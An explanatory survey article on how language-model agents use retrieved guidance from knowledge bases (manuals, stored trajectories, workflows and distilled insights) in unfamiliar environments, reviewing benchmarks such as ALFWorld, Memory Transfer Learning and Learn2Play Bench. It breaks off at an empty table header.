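# Knowledge-base retrieval as guidance for language-model agents in unfamiliar environments

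## What is retrieved guidance, and where did the idea come from?

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly reads an observation, chooses an action and sees the result. The software around the model, which supplies its tools, memory and prompts, is called a harness. Many harnesses include a knowledge base, a store outside the model's weights that holds entries about tasks or environments. An entry might be a page from a manual, a record of an earlier run, a general rule, or a skill, which is a packaged set of instructions for a class of tasks. Skills are now a common form of stored knowledge. *FACET* (2026), a paper on generating practice tasks for agents, describes them as "portable procedural knowledge".

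Retrieval means choosing a few entries from a knowledge base that fit the current situation and placing them in the model's context. Retrieved guidance is the advice in those entries about how to act, available before the agent has any evidence of its own. It matters most in an unfamiliar environment, where the agent has little else to base its first few actions on except what the model learned in training.

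### One task, step by step

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a text-based household simulator. In one task, an agent in a kitchen must find a mug, cool it and put it in a cabinet. The simulator has more than 500 training tasks of this cool-and-place type alone. Each run opens with a sentence that places the agent in the middle of a room and lists the furniture in view. The agent then types commands from a short list, which in the version printed in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) includes "go to", "take", "open", "cool" and "put". A command that fails returns only "Nothing happens".

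With an empty knowledge base, the agent would probably check counters and drawers one at a time. Suppose instead that the knowledge base has an entry from an earlier run in another kitchen: mugs tend to be near the coffee machine, and to cool something you carry it to the fridge and use the cool command there. The harness matches the task to this entry and adds the entry to the prompt, so the agent goes to the coffee machine first. This saves a fair number of commands if the mug is there and wastes one trip if it isn't.

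The advice about the fridge carries a different risk. If a simulator cooled a mug only when it sat inside the fridge with the door shut, the agent would type the cool command, read "Nothing happens", and be unable to tell whether the entry was wrong or the command had a typo. Shridhar and colleagues noticed that a fully deterministic agent tends to repeat the same failed command here, because the reply contains nothing to learn from.

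In a survey of agent memory, Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, write one turn of the loop as

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t), \qquad m_t = \mathrm{Retrieve}(M, o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, $I$ is the fixed instruction, $M$ is the whole knowledge base and $m_t$ is the few entries retrieved from it. The model, with weights $\theta$, uses the observation, instruction and retrieved entries to assign a probability to each possible action, then samples the action $a_t$. Built-in knowledge is stored in $\theta$, while retrieved guidance enters through $m_t$. The formula doesn't specify how much weight the model gives to the entries or the observation when they conflict, which is where most problems with retrieved guidance begin.

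### Two meanings of "prior"

Researchers often call such guidance a prior, loosely meaning advice or an expectation that the agent holds before it has observed the environment. Luo and colleagues use "policy prior" for general rules drawn from many trajectories (a trajectory is the full record of observations, actions and results from one run). Shridhar and colleagues use "semantic priors" for expectations such as that apples are in the kitchen.

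In Bayesian statistics the word is stricter. A prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses, and evidence changes it by a fixed rule:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

Suppose the prior gives a probability of 0.6 that the mug is by the coffee machine, 0.3 that it is in a cabinet, and 0.1 that it is somewhere else. The agent looks by the coffee machine and doesn't find it. If a look there would certainly have revealed the mug, Bayes' rule lowers the first probability to zero and raises the other two to 0.75 and 0.25.

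A sentence in a prompt, such as "Mugs tend to be near the coffee machine", doesn't state a probability, and nothing forces the model to lower its confidence by the right amount after it sees an empty counter. The model may give up on the advice at once, or go back and check the coffee machine again. So text in a prompt is only loosely a Bayesian prior, and researchers have to measure case by case whether an agent behaves as though it were updating one.

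### Four kinds of unfamiliarity

How well an entry carries over depends on what exactly is new about the environment.

In the mildest case, the objects or layout are new but the rules are the same. ALFWorld tests this with 120 rooms. Some are rooms the agent saw in training, with the objects moved, and others are new to it, with different furniture and floor plans. The fridge cools things in all of them, so an entry on how to cool a mug still holds in the new rooms, but an entry on where the mug was may be useless.

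A task can also be new while the rules stay the same. For example, an agent whose entries are all about washing apples might be asked to cool a mug. Both tasks begin with a search and end with putting the object somewhere, and only the middle differs, so the agent has to work out which part of the old entry applies.

New rules or a new interface cause more trouble. *Mars* (2024) describes altered versions of Crafter, a small survival game modelled on Minecraft. GPT-4 already knew the ordinary game well, answering 81% of 72 multiple-choice questions about it correctly. When the researchers also put the ordinary game's rules in the agent's prompt, its reward fell in one type of altered world. They tentatively suggest that stressing the ordinary rules made it harder for the model to cope with a world that broke them. Doing worse with retrieved entries than without them is called negative transfer.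 The rules in this experiment were supplied directly rather than retrieved, but an entry from the wrong environment would reach the model in the same form.

Finally, a stored entry can become outdated when the rules change. A website might move its checkout button, or an update might rename a command. Luo and colleagues point out that outdated knowledge often fails without any sign and can still look highly relevant to the task. This is a problem because retrieval selects entries by relevance, and the entry about the old checkout page is still the best match for a question about checking out.

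Mismatch is any difference between an entry's source environment and the current one that changes which actions work. Drift is mismatch that arises because the environment changed after the entry was stored. An agent seldom knows in advance which kind of unfamiliarity it faces, because a kitchen, for example, looks like a kitchen in either case.

### The Civilization II manual

The idea of guiding a player with written advice is older than language-model agents. *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (Branavan, Silver and Barzilay, 2012) describes a program that played the strategy game Civilization II using the game's official 2,083-sentence manual. Advice is useful in this game because a player controls about 18 units with about 15 possible actions each, which makes roughly $10^{21}$ combinations per turn.

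The program chose its moves by simulation. At every turn it played 500 practice games forward from the current position, each 20 steps long, and then made the move with the best average result. The manual came in during the practice games:

1. For each candidate action $a$ in state $s$, the program picked one sentence $y$ from the manual $d$ as the relevant one, with probability proportional to $e^{u \cdot \phi(y, s, a, d)}$. The features $\phi$ record things like whether a word in the sentence also names something on the map.
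2. It labelled each word of that sentence as describing an action, describing a state of the game, or background.
3. It estimated the action's value as a weighted sum of features that combine the game with the labelled sentence. One such feature is "the action is irrigate and the sentence has 'irrigate' as an action word". Usually it then took the action with the highest value, and now and then a random one.
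4. At the end of the practice game it compared its estimate with the score it actually got, and adjusted all the weights, including those that had picked the sentence.

The program had to learn from the scores which sentences in the manual were relevant, without being told, and it learned this afresh at every turn. The manual made it more likely to try certain actions in practice games, and it used the results of those games to choose its move. A language-model agent usually can't play practice games first, so when it gets bad advice, it tries it out in the real environment.

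In full-length games against the computer opponent the program won 65.4% of the time. The best version without the manual won 31.5%. (Older accounts quote higher figures for both. A bug had been crashing the game more often when the program was losing, and Branavan and colleagues corrected the numbers.)

Only part of that gain came from the meaning of the manual. The same researchers ran a control on a shorter test, which counted only wins within the first 100 steps. The program won 53.7% of games with the manual, 26.1% without it, and 40.3% with a scrambled manual that had the same words in random order. So about half of the improvement remained when the text made no sense, presumably because the version with text was also a larger and more flexible network. The other half, some 13 percentage points, came from the advice itself. That is still a substantial effect, but much smaller than the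 headline comparison suggests.

The manual also helped mostly at the start. The researchers mixed its sentences with an equal number from the *Wall Street Journal*, and the program chose manual sentences 94.2% of the time in the first 25 steps and 71.8% on average over the game. When they took the manual away after step 50, the program won just as often as before. They attribute this to the manual's writers having beginners in mind and covering the opening. Whatever the reason, this is the pattern to hope for, because guidance of this kind should matter most before the player has evidence of its own.

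### From manuals to rewards

Before large language models, the hard part was turning text into actions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning by Reading Manuals*, call this a semantic mismatch, because a manual describes goals and strategies while the player can only take basic actions such as stepping left or picking something up. They used a test called RTFM (Read to Fight Monsters), in which a generated document lists which monsters belong to which team and which weapons beat which kind of monster. The player has to combine several of these facts to know what to pick up. In their solution, one network read the document and chose the next object to reach, and another moved the player there. The documents in RTFM are always true of the game at hand, so the test measures reading but not whether a player would trust a document that was wrong.

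*Read and Reap the Rewards* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) introduced Read and Reward, a system that used real manuals for Atari games. A question-answering model pulled out passages on the aim of the game and on what happens when the player hits each important object. A larger language model then answered a yes-or-no question about the object, such as whether the player should hit a ghost to win. From then on, each time the player touched that object, a learning algorithm received 5 extra points if the answer was yes or lost 5 if it was no. The system thus turned the manual into small rewards and penalties, and the player learned from them in the ordinary way, over many games.

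This helped most when the game itself gave little feedback. When the researchers withheld the score until the end of each game, a standard learner named A2C scored −5 in Tennis with the manual and −23 without it. In Ms. Pac-Man, it scored 580 with the manual and 452 without. But the paper's claim that the manual helped consistently is too strong. In a repeat over three random seeds, A2C scored −4.5 on Breakout with the manual and 2.1 without. Breakout only awards points, so the negative score may be a misprint, but as printed it contradicts the claim. The largest training speed-up, 112-fold, also comes from Breakout; for the other two games it was twofold or less. The paper's text and table caption are inconsistent about whether the score was withheld in the speed-up experiment.

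A yes or no per object also captures very little of a manual. Ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man are deadly until the player eats an energy pill, after which they are worth chasing, and a fixed penalty for touching ghosts cannot represent that change. This loss of detail probably explains why a few lines from Wikipedia worked as well as the official manual, since both led to much the same answers.

### What language models changed

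A language model can use a manual as written. In *SPRING* (2023), GPT-4 played the game Crafter after reading the academic paper that introduced it. Without any training on Crafter, GPT-4 achieved a game score 88% higher than that of the best trained player, though its reward was only 5% higher. Trained players typically need millions of steps of training. The results depended heavily on how capable the model was. With the same paper and method, GPT-3.5 collected a reward of 3.3, compared with 12.3 for GPT-4.

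Reading a text directly does not supply information the text leaves out. *SmartPlay* (2023), a collection of games for testing language-model agents, uses the same Crafter paper as a manual and notes that the paper omits the amounts of wood needed for a crafting table and stone needed for a furnace. An agent has to find these amounts by trying.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TextAtari*, tested manuals more widely. They turned 23 Atari games into running text descriptions and gave them to three small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one condition, the prompt held only a synopsis of the game, its goal, the legal actions and the current state. A second added a summary of the game's manual, at most 300 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). A third replaced the manual summary with an excerpt from an expert's play. Manuals and expert play together raised scores by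 more than 100% on average, and they helped more reliably than asking the model to reason step by step.

That average combines manuals with demonstrations, so it does not show the effect of the manuals alone. The starting scores were also very low. Agents stayed below a tenth of human performance in over 90% of the combinations tested, and an agent that doubles such a low score still plays poorly. These models were small even for 2025.

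Newer models give different results. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) consists of 70 short text games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of them. Given a brief description of the rules, with no hints on strategy, it won 69. It also almost stopped using the sandbox that many of the games provide for free experiments. For a strong model, then, nearly all the difficulty came from not knowing the rules, and reading them replaced exploration (actions taken to learn about the environment). However, the descriptions were correct, and Battleday and colleagues supplied the right one for each game. A knowledge base may contain errors, and retrieval may return the wrong entry. An agent that has stopped experimenting will have trouble noticing when it has the wrong one.

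### Test environments

Much of the research on retrieved guidance uses the same few environments:

- ALFWorld is the household simulator from the mug example, with six types of task, all of them playable through text commands.
- ScienceWorld, from Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *ScienceWorld*, has the agent carry out elementary-school science experiments by text command, such as finding out whether an unknown material conducts electricity. It has 30 task types and over 200 kinds of object, according to *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (2025).
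- WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent searches for and buys a product that fits a written request. A catalogue of benchmarks by Li and colleagues puts it at about 10,000 tasks of 5 to 50 steps.
- MiniGrid is a family of small grid worlds with walls, doors and keys, about 20 tasks in the same catalogue, with a horizon of around 100 steps.
- Terminal-Bench gives the agent a command line and a real piece of computer work, for instance compiling code or repairing a broken configuration. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes 89 hand-made tasks, each with an instruction, an isolated environment, a set of tests and a reference solution. In version 2.1, which *Occamy-1.0* (2026) uses, the agent never sees the tests, and a task counts only if every one of them passes.

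## What should be stored: full records, summaries or general rules?

Whoever builds a knowledge base has to decide how much of the long log from each run to keep. The full log shows exactly what happened in one environment. A short rule drawn from it may apply in many more environments, but it leaves out nearly all the details, including some that may matter later. Two studies from 2026 tested this trade-off and seem to disagree, since one favours short rules and the other favours full logs.

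### One run in four forms

*Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared four forms of entry taken from earlier systems. The table applies them to an invented run of the mug task, in which the agent finds the mug, tries to cool it in the wrong place, and then cools it in the fridge.

| Form | The entry | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Task: put a cool mug in a cabinet. Go to counter 1: no mug. Go to coffee machine: mug 1 here. Take mug 1: done. Cool mug 1: nothing happens. Go to fridge 1: done. Cool mug 1: done. Go to cabinet 2: done. Put mug 1: done. | Every command and its result, including the failure | The agent's reasons |
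| Workflow | Goal: cool an object and put it away. Take mug 1, go to fridge 1, cool mug 1, go to cabinet 2, put mug 1. | The commands that mattered, in order | The results, the search and the failed attempt |
| Summary | The agent had to cool a mug and store it. The mug was by the coffee machine. Cooling failed at first because the agent was not at the fridge. | The course of the run and an explanation of the outcome | The exact commands |
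| Insight | Go to the right appliance before using it. If a command has no effect, check where you are standing. | A lesson that also fits ovens and sinks | Where the mug was, and how much evidence the lesson rests on |

In symbols, a run on task $t$ is a list of reasoning steps $r_i$, actions $a_i$ and observations $o_i$. A trajectory entry leaves out the reasoning:

$$M_T = (t, [(a_1, o_1), \ldots, (a_n, o_n)])$$

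A language model writes the other three forms from the full run. Each insight must have a title, a description and advice that mentions no specific files or details.

The summary and the insight also add an explanation that isn't in the log. The log records only that cooling failed in one place and worked in another. The model inferred that the fridge made the difference, and that inference could be wrong.

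An insight of this kind comes from a single run. Luo and colleagues reserve the term "experience" for rules drawn from a whole group of similar trajectories, with the condition that the rules $\mathcal{K}$ are much shorter than the trajectories $\tau$ behind them:

$$|\mathcal{K}| \ll \sum_{\tau} |\tau|$$

A rule drawn from many runs has more evidence behind it than a rule drawn from one, but the two look the same once they are written down.

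### Entries from other kinds of task

Kim and colleagues tested which form still helps when the entries come from a different kind of work. They used six coding benchmarks: LiveCodeBench (programming contests), Aider Polyglot (exercises in several languages), SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software projects), Terminal-Bench 2, ReplicationBench (calculations from research papers) and MLGym-Bench (machine-learning research). They sampled 100 tasks from each benchmark that had more than 100.

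The agent first attempted the tasks without any entries, and a language model judged each run a success or a failure. Both kinds of run became entries, with failures written as examples of what to avoid. During the test, the harness retrieved three entries for each task, always from the five benchmarks other than the task's own. The source task might still share a command line or a programming language with the current one.

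A task counted as solved if any of three attempts passed. The table converts the success rates Kim and colleagues report for GPT-5-mini into numbers of tasks, and the totals reproduce the paper's averages exactly.

| Benchmark | Tasks | No entries | Trajectory | Workflow | Summary | Insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 100 | 91 | 94 | 92 | 93 | 93 |
| Aider Polyglot | 100 | 47 | 49 | 47 | 46 | 47 |
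| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 73 | 77 | 77 | 76 | 77 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 28 | 24 | 31 | 33 | 32 |
| ReplicationBench | 90 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 17 |
| MLGym-Bench | 12 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 491 | 257 | 262 | 264 | 268 | 275 |
| Average | | 0.523 | 0.534 | 0.538 | 0.546 | 0.560 |

The averages rise as the stored form becomes more general. Trajectories lowered the score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 0.315 to 0.270, a case of negative transfer. Two other models also improved with insights, DeepSeek V3.2 from 0.542 to 0.568 and Qwen3-Coder from 0.483 to 0.501.

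These differences are small, though. Agents solved 18 more tasks with insights than with no entries, and 13 more than with trajectories. The largest gain in the paper, 8.3 percentage points on MLGym-Bench, amounts to a single task. When Kim and colleagues measured average success per attempt instead, the gain from insights fell from 3.7 points to 1.9, and the gain from trajectories fell from 1.1 to 0.3.

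The search method also differed between forms. The harness found trajectories by comparing task descriptions, but for the other three forms it had the model write a short plan and searched with that. Some of the advantage of insights could therefore come from better searching rather than from their form.

Kim and colleagues also ran a more controlled test that kept the form fixed. They asked a model to guess which task each insight came from, using only the insight, and then compared the 30% whose source task was easiest to identify with the 30% whose source task was hardest to identify. The vaguer group scored 0.534 on three benchmarks and the more specific group 0.523. This difference is in the same direction as the main result, but it is only about one point.

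### What carried over, and what misled

The entries helped mostly by teaching agents working habits. GPT-5 sorted the cases in which an agent failed without insights and succeeded with them. It attributed only 5.5% of the benefit to a specific algorithm or data structure, and the rest to habits like inspecting before editing, making small changes and testing them. In one case, an agent fixing a bug in Django, a web framework, used an insight from a programming contest to write a quick test inside the command line, and solved a task it had failed before.

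Kim and colleagues also looked at tasks that the agent solved only without entries, and describe three kinds of negative transfer. In domain-mismatched anchoring, an entry that superficially resembles the task leads the agent to make wrong assumptions about it. In false validation confidence, an entry about checking leads the agent to run a superficial check, pass it and stop, although the real requirements are stricter. In misapplied best practice, the agent follows a familiar routine that breaks the new task's rules.

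In one of their examples, an agent had a workflow for writing a new file in R. It applied the same pattern to a C++ project and overwrote existing files without looking at how they were organised. In another, an agent copied a command from a trajectory, including an option called `sparse` that the installed version of the library no longer accepted, and the program crashed.

Insights can also mislead. One insight was to check that all the necessary files exist before starting an expensive experiment. The agent took this as a reason to do only a short training run, even though the task needed properly trained models. Nothing in the advice was false or tied to another environment, but a general statement leaves more room for interpretation.

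The paper also offers a mathematical argument for abstraction. It splits the numerical representation of an entry $m$ into a general part $z_{\text{inv}}$ and a specific part $z_{\text{sp}}$, and models the entry's usefulness for a task $x$ as

$$U(x, m) \propto \langle e(x), z_{\text{inv}}(m) \rangle - \langle e(x), z_{\text{sp}}(m) \rangle$$

where $e(x)$ represents the task and the angle brackets measure how well two representations line up. If the total size is fixed, a more general entry has a smaller specific part to subtract, so its expected usefulness rises.

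This follows almost directly from the assumption that the specific part of an entry is misleading noise on an unseen task. That assumption may be reasonable when the entry comes from another benchmark. But in an environment the agent has visited before, the specific part might be exactly what the agent needs, and subtracting it would be wrong.

### Learning a game with strange rules

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests that other situation, in which an agent returns to the same environment. It introduces 20 text games with hidden rules, many of them counterintuitive. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but working hard does not. A model can't know such rules from training, so it can improve only by playing.

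The agent played each game for five episodes, or ten if the game was hard, and the whole sequence was repeated three times from scratch. Ten games were identical in every episode. In the other ten, the characters, objects or layout changed between episodes, but the underlying rule stayed the same.

Li and colleagues compared six ways of carrying experience from one episode to the next, four of which correspond roughly to the forms above. The harness put everything it had kept into the prompt instead of retrieving a few entries. The table gives the average peak score and, after the slash, the average score over all episodes. A score of 100 is a reference value, which in most games is the best possible result.

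| Method | What it keeps | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Nothing | 54.7 / 31.9 | 53.4 / 36.6 | 48.7 / 30.5 |
| Memory | Full histories | 63.3 / 48.0 | 60.9 / 48.2 | 48.7 / 37.3 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | Workflows from successful episodes | 56.1 / 37.0 | 50.7 / 37.8 | 47.0 / 28.9 |
| Reflexion | Short lessons from each episode | 61.6 / 40.4 | 64.8 / 48.8 | 53.5 / 34.4 |
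| ReasoningBank | Insights | 59.9 / 40.1 | 60.2 / 45.3 | 51.9 / 32.5 |
| EvoTest | A guiding prompt, plus a program that tracks the game | 62.4 / 48.0 | 66.1 / 51.3 | 47.5 / 31.8 |

With Kimi K3, full histories had the highest peak score and tied with EvoTest on average score. They also gave the fastest improvement, 4.69 points per episode compared with 3.35 for Reflexion. With Claude Opus 5, EvoTest and Reflexion both beat full histories. Most of these figures vary by two to four points between repeats, so the 0.9-point lead in peak score with Kimi K3 means little. It is fair to say that full histories can outperform more elaborate methods, but not that they are better in general.

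Workflows did worst among the methods that store anything. Agent Workflow Memory discards failed episodes, and in a game with hidden rules, those failures probably contain much of the information.

Li and colleagues suggest that distilling can turn a half-understood event into a firm rule. Their example is GemForge, a game about combining ingredients into increasingly valuable gems. An agent using EvoTest with Opus 5 had tried only one gem fusion, jade with opal, which produced worthless slag. A later version of its prompt prohibited all fusions at that level and the next, including an untried one that would have worked. The agent scored 83 out of a possible 791 points.

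*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) also reports the same error. It lists the error as a type of distortion, in which an observation loses its conditions or gains unwarranted certainty as it becomes a lesson.

GemForge is only limited evidence, however. A different Opus 5 agent still had its earlier episodes in the session when it saw a fusion fail and concluded "never combine tier-3 gems". It then repeated a plan worth 426 points. So an agent can overgeneralize even when it still has the evidence. And with Kimi K3, EvoTest reached an average peak of 81.8 in this same game, against 28.6 for full histories. Li and colleagues say the case doesn't show that compression caused the overall difference.

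### People and harnesses

College students also played, with 21 to 30 people per game. Taking the best player in each game gives a peak human score of 84.3, slightly above the 81.8 of the best agent, Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness. This compares a different winner in every game with a single agent. The average participant scored 43.6, below almost all the agents.

In the games that stayed identical, the top three players varied their actions more between episodes than Opus 5 agents did (a similarity of 0.54 compared with 0.66). After a worse episode, the players set a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents, though the players' figure is based on only 39 such cases.

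The harness mattered at least as much as the form of storage. In OpenCode, a coding harness that lets the model decide when to look back at earlier feedback or run a calculation, Opus 5 peaked at 74.5, higher than with any of the six methods. Kimi K3 also improved, to 68.5. GPT-5 Mini fell to 34.0, so a weaker model may not use that freedom well.

### When the surface changes

Li and colleagues also made a fixed version of each of the ten games with changing details, to compare learning speed. In OpenCode, Claude Sonnet 5 gained 4.90 points per episode in the fixed versions and 2.23 in the changing ones. Opus 5's gain dropped only from 4.10 to 3.51, and Qwen 3.8 Max's rose slightly.

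A possible explanation appears in the logs of a game about choosing dishes for a king, whose tastes stay the same while the menu changes every time. One GPT-5 Mini agent kept serving the dish in the same menu position, even though the king had both accepted and rejected dishes from there. An Opus 5 agent compared the accepted and rejected dishes, worked out what they had in common, and applied that to each new menu. Both agents had the same kind of record available, but only the Opus 5 agent had identified why a choice had worked.

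### Do the two studies conflict?

These results don't directly contradict each other, because Kim and colleagues used entries from other benchmarks, while Li and colleagues returned agents to the same game. A natural explanation is that details help in environments similar to the one they came from but mislead in less similar ones.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared raw trajectories with distilled versions of the same trajectories, within one benchmark at a time. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 54% of tasks with no memory, 90% with all the raw trajectories, and between 58% and 85% with the distilled versions. A distilled version outperformed the raw trajectories in two of the seven combinations of model and benchmark.

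*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) measures an agent's gain on its first attempt at a new variant of a task separately from its gain within a variant. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a system that kept notes carried knowledge to new variants best, while keeping the plain history in the prompt led to faster adaptation within a variant.

The results in *Memory Transfer Learning* may fit too. Trajectories did as well as insights or slightly better on LiveCodeBench, Aider Polyglot and SWE-bench Verified. Their overall disadvantage comes entirely from Terminal-Bench 2, ReplicationBench and MLGym-Bench. The first three benchmarks cover ordinary programming, so their tasks may have more in common with each other than the tasks in the other three do. But nobody measured how similar each retrieved entry was to its task, so this is a guess.

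*Learn2Play Bench* allows a more direct check. If distance is the explanation, full histories should lose some of their advantage when the game's details change. The table shows how far full histories lead two distilling methods in average score. The table includes ReasoningBank because Kim and colleagues modelled their insights on it.

| Full histories compared with | Model | Lead in identical games | Lead in changing games |
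|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | Kimi K3 | +5.2 | +10.3 |
| Reflexion | Claude Opus 5 | +5.3 | −7.2 |
| Reflexion | GPT-5 Mini | +7.0 | −1.9 |
| ReasoningBank | Kimi K3 | +1.4 | +15.3 |
| ReasoningBank | Claude Opus 5 | +2.0 | +4.0 |
| ReasoningBank | GPT-5 Mini | +7.3 | +1.8 |

The lead shrinks in three rows and grows in the other three, so the comparison provides no support. It is also rough, because the two columns come from different games.

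Li and colleagues ran a cleaner test for Opus 5, using matched games. When the games' details changed, learning speed with full histories fell from 3.76 to 2.88 points per episode, a larger drop than with Reflexion (3.33 to 2.70) or ReasoningBank (2.48 to 2.09), as expected if distance matters. But full histories still gave the fastest learning of the six methods in both conditions, and EvoTest, which distils, lost a larger share of its learning speed.

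A new menu with the same rule is a much smaller change than going from a programming contest to a research paper, so the distance between tasks might matter only when it is larger. But distance can't explain why the methods rank differently for Kimi K3 and Opus 5, since both played the same games. The ranking must depend partly on how well each model writes lessons and reads long histories.

Two other differences between the studies could matter as much as distance. One is what the agent was missing. GPT-5-mini already knew how to program, and it benefited from a reminder to work carefully, which fits in two sentences. A GemForge player needs to know which gems combine, and general advice doesn't include that.

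The other is how often a model rewrites the stored lessons. Kim and colleagues wrote each insight once, while EvoTest revises its prompt after every episode. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of such revision on ARC-AGI puzzles, small visual problems that require inferring a rule from examples. GPT-5.4 solved 76.6% of them with raw trajectories and 43.2% with lessons that it kept rewriting. When it wrote each new lesson without seeing or changing the old ones, it solved 70.0%. So most of the drop came from revising the lessons, and less than seven points came from distilling the trajectories into lessons.

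Testing my reading of "distance" would require storing the same entries in all four versions, retrieving them the same way, and trying them on tasks that become less similar to the source one step at a time. Nobody has published an experiment in this form.

### Which details to keep

The kind of detail also matters. *MemTransfer* (2026) tests agents that have to reach several goals in a scene after seeing a demonstration. When the agent started from a new position, summaries held up better than full records of the demonstration. The summaries gave the specific locations of items, landmarks and passages. Unlike a sequence of movements, these facts stay true wherever the agent starts. Very general knowledge, such as approaching a target through an open aisle, did worse than the summaries and did not reliably help compared with having no demonstration.

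*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar problem with a single value.

This 2026 paper follows Claude Opus 5 through a game with mirrored controls, where the action that brings two markers together reverses from one level to the next. In all three runs, the agent carried the old direction into the new level because its script stored the direction as a fixed value. In two of the runs, the agent then rewrote the script to take the direction as an input, keeping the rest of the procedure as detailed as before. The agents never made that change in their written notes, where they kept stating each level's direction as a fact.

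How closely two tasks are related also depends on more than their subject. The 2026 benchmark *EvoMemBench* offers some evidence for this. Agents benefited fairly steadily from experience carried between different tool-use environments, but less steadily within ALFWorld, where the effect was sometimes negative. *EvoMemBench* attributes the difference to the sequence of decisions that tool-use tasks tend to share, such as checking the current state, choosing the next call and verifying the result.

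Abstract lessons don't always generalise either. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly gave an agent puzzles from one narrow family, the lessons it wrote worked on exact repeats but failed on simple variations. In ALFWorld they saw the opposite problem, as lessons lost the conditions under which they applied and interfered with a related type of task.

Each form fails in its own way, so some researchers recommend keeping more than one. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends keeping general rules linked to the episodes behind them, so that an agent can check the evidence if a rule works badly. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), the model records alongside each insight when it applies and when it doesn't. Concrete procedures remain riskier to give an agent because it can execute them unchanged. Both *STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *When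 Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) describe this danger.

*Learning How to Remember* (2026) stores memories in a hierarchy, with raw trajectories at the bottom and abstract knowledge at the top. The agent gets detailed entries for tasks that closely resemble earlier ones and abstract entries for the rest, so the method depends on measuring that resemblance accurately.

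## How does the agent find the entry that fits its situation?

A knowledge base can hold thousands of entries, and only a few fit in a prompt. The harness has to select those likely to suit the agent's situation, often before the agent has done anything. Most systems do this by comparing texts for similarity of meaning, according to the survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026).

### Similarity search, step by step

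1. The harness forms a query. This can be the task description, a plan the model has just written, or the latest observation.
2. An embedding model, which is a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers (a vector), converts the query. It has already converted every entry in the same way. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. The harness compares the query vector $q$ with each entry vector $e$ by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite:

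$$\cos(q, e) = \frac{q \cdot e}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert e \rVert}$$

4. It ranks the entries by this number and puts the text of the top $K$ into the prompt.

The harness can compare one piece of text and give the agent another. For instance, it might match the current task description to a stored one, then paste in the whole trajectory saved with it. BM25, a common alternative, ranks entries by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Some systems combine the two methods.

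### When the closest entry is the wrong one

None of these steps tests whether an entry's advice suits the goal. Suppose an embedding model produced only three numbers for each text. The first measures how much the text is about mugs, the second measures how much it is about cabinets, and the third is positive for cooling and negative for heating.

| Text | Vector | Similarity to the task |
|---|---|---|
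| Task: cool a mug and put it in a cabinet | (2, 2, 1) | |
| Entry A: heat a mug and put it in a cabinet | (2, 2, −1) | 7/9 ≈ 0.78 |
| Entry B: cool a tomato and put it in a cabinet | (0, 2, 1) | 5/(3√5) ≈ 0.75 |
| Entry C: put a mug on a desk | (2, 0, 0) | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 |

If the harness retrieves only one entry, it gets A, and the agent takes the mug to the microwave. Only B mentions the fridge. A ranks first because it matches on both objects, and the one difference that matters is only a small number in the vector. If the embedding model doubled the third number in every vector, B's score would rise to 0.82 and A's would fall to 0.33. Retrieving two entries would add B, but the agent would then have to choose between the microwave and the fridge.

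Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers without such clear labels, so a developer can't simply give the goal more weight. Real harnesses sometimes retrieve a procedure for the opposite goal.

### Searching once or at every step

The simplest harness searches once, at the start. *SLEA-RL* (2026) argues for searching again before every action, because by step 20 of a household task the agent's surroundings may have little to do with the original request. The paper puts this as an inequality, which in simpler notation reads:

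$$I(a; E_{\text{now}} \mid o) \ge I(a; E_{\text{start}} \mid o)$$

Here $a$ is the best action at the current step, $o$ is the current observation, $E_{\text{now}}$ is the entries found by searching with that observation, and $E_{\text{start}}$ is the entries found at the start by searching with the task description. $I$ measures how much the entries reduce uncertainty about the best action. The inequality may not hold. An agent can't tell from seeing a kitchen whether the mug should end up hot or cold, so a search based only on the observation could easily return worse entries.

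In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches with a deliberately simple system called ExpRAG. Its knowledge base holds whole trajectories, mostly from a scripted expert, and doesn't change during a test. It includes failed runs, which the prompt lists separately from successful ones. One version retrieves entries once, at the start, by comparing task descriptions. The other retrieves entries before every action by comparing the agent's history so far with the stored trajectories, and replaces the previously retrieved entries with the new ones.

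To test how the agent performs on tasks unlike those stored, the researchers divided ALFWorld's six task types into an easy half and a hard half. The hard half consists of cooling something, heating something and placing two objects, so it includes the mug task. The table shows the percentage of hard tasks that Ministral 3 8B, a small open model, solved without extra training. The model solved none of them when it had no entries.

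| Runs retrieved | Knowledge base | Search once | Search at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
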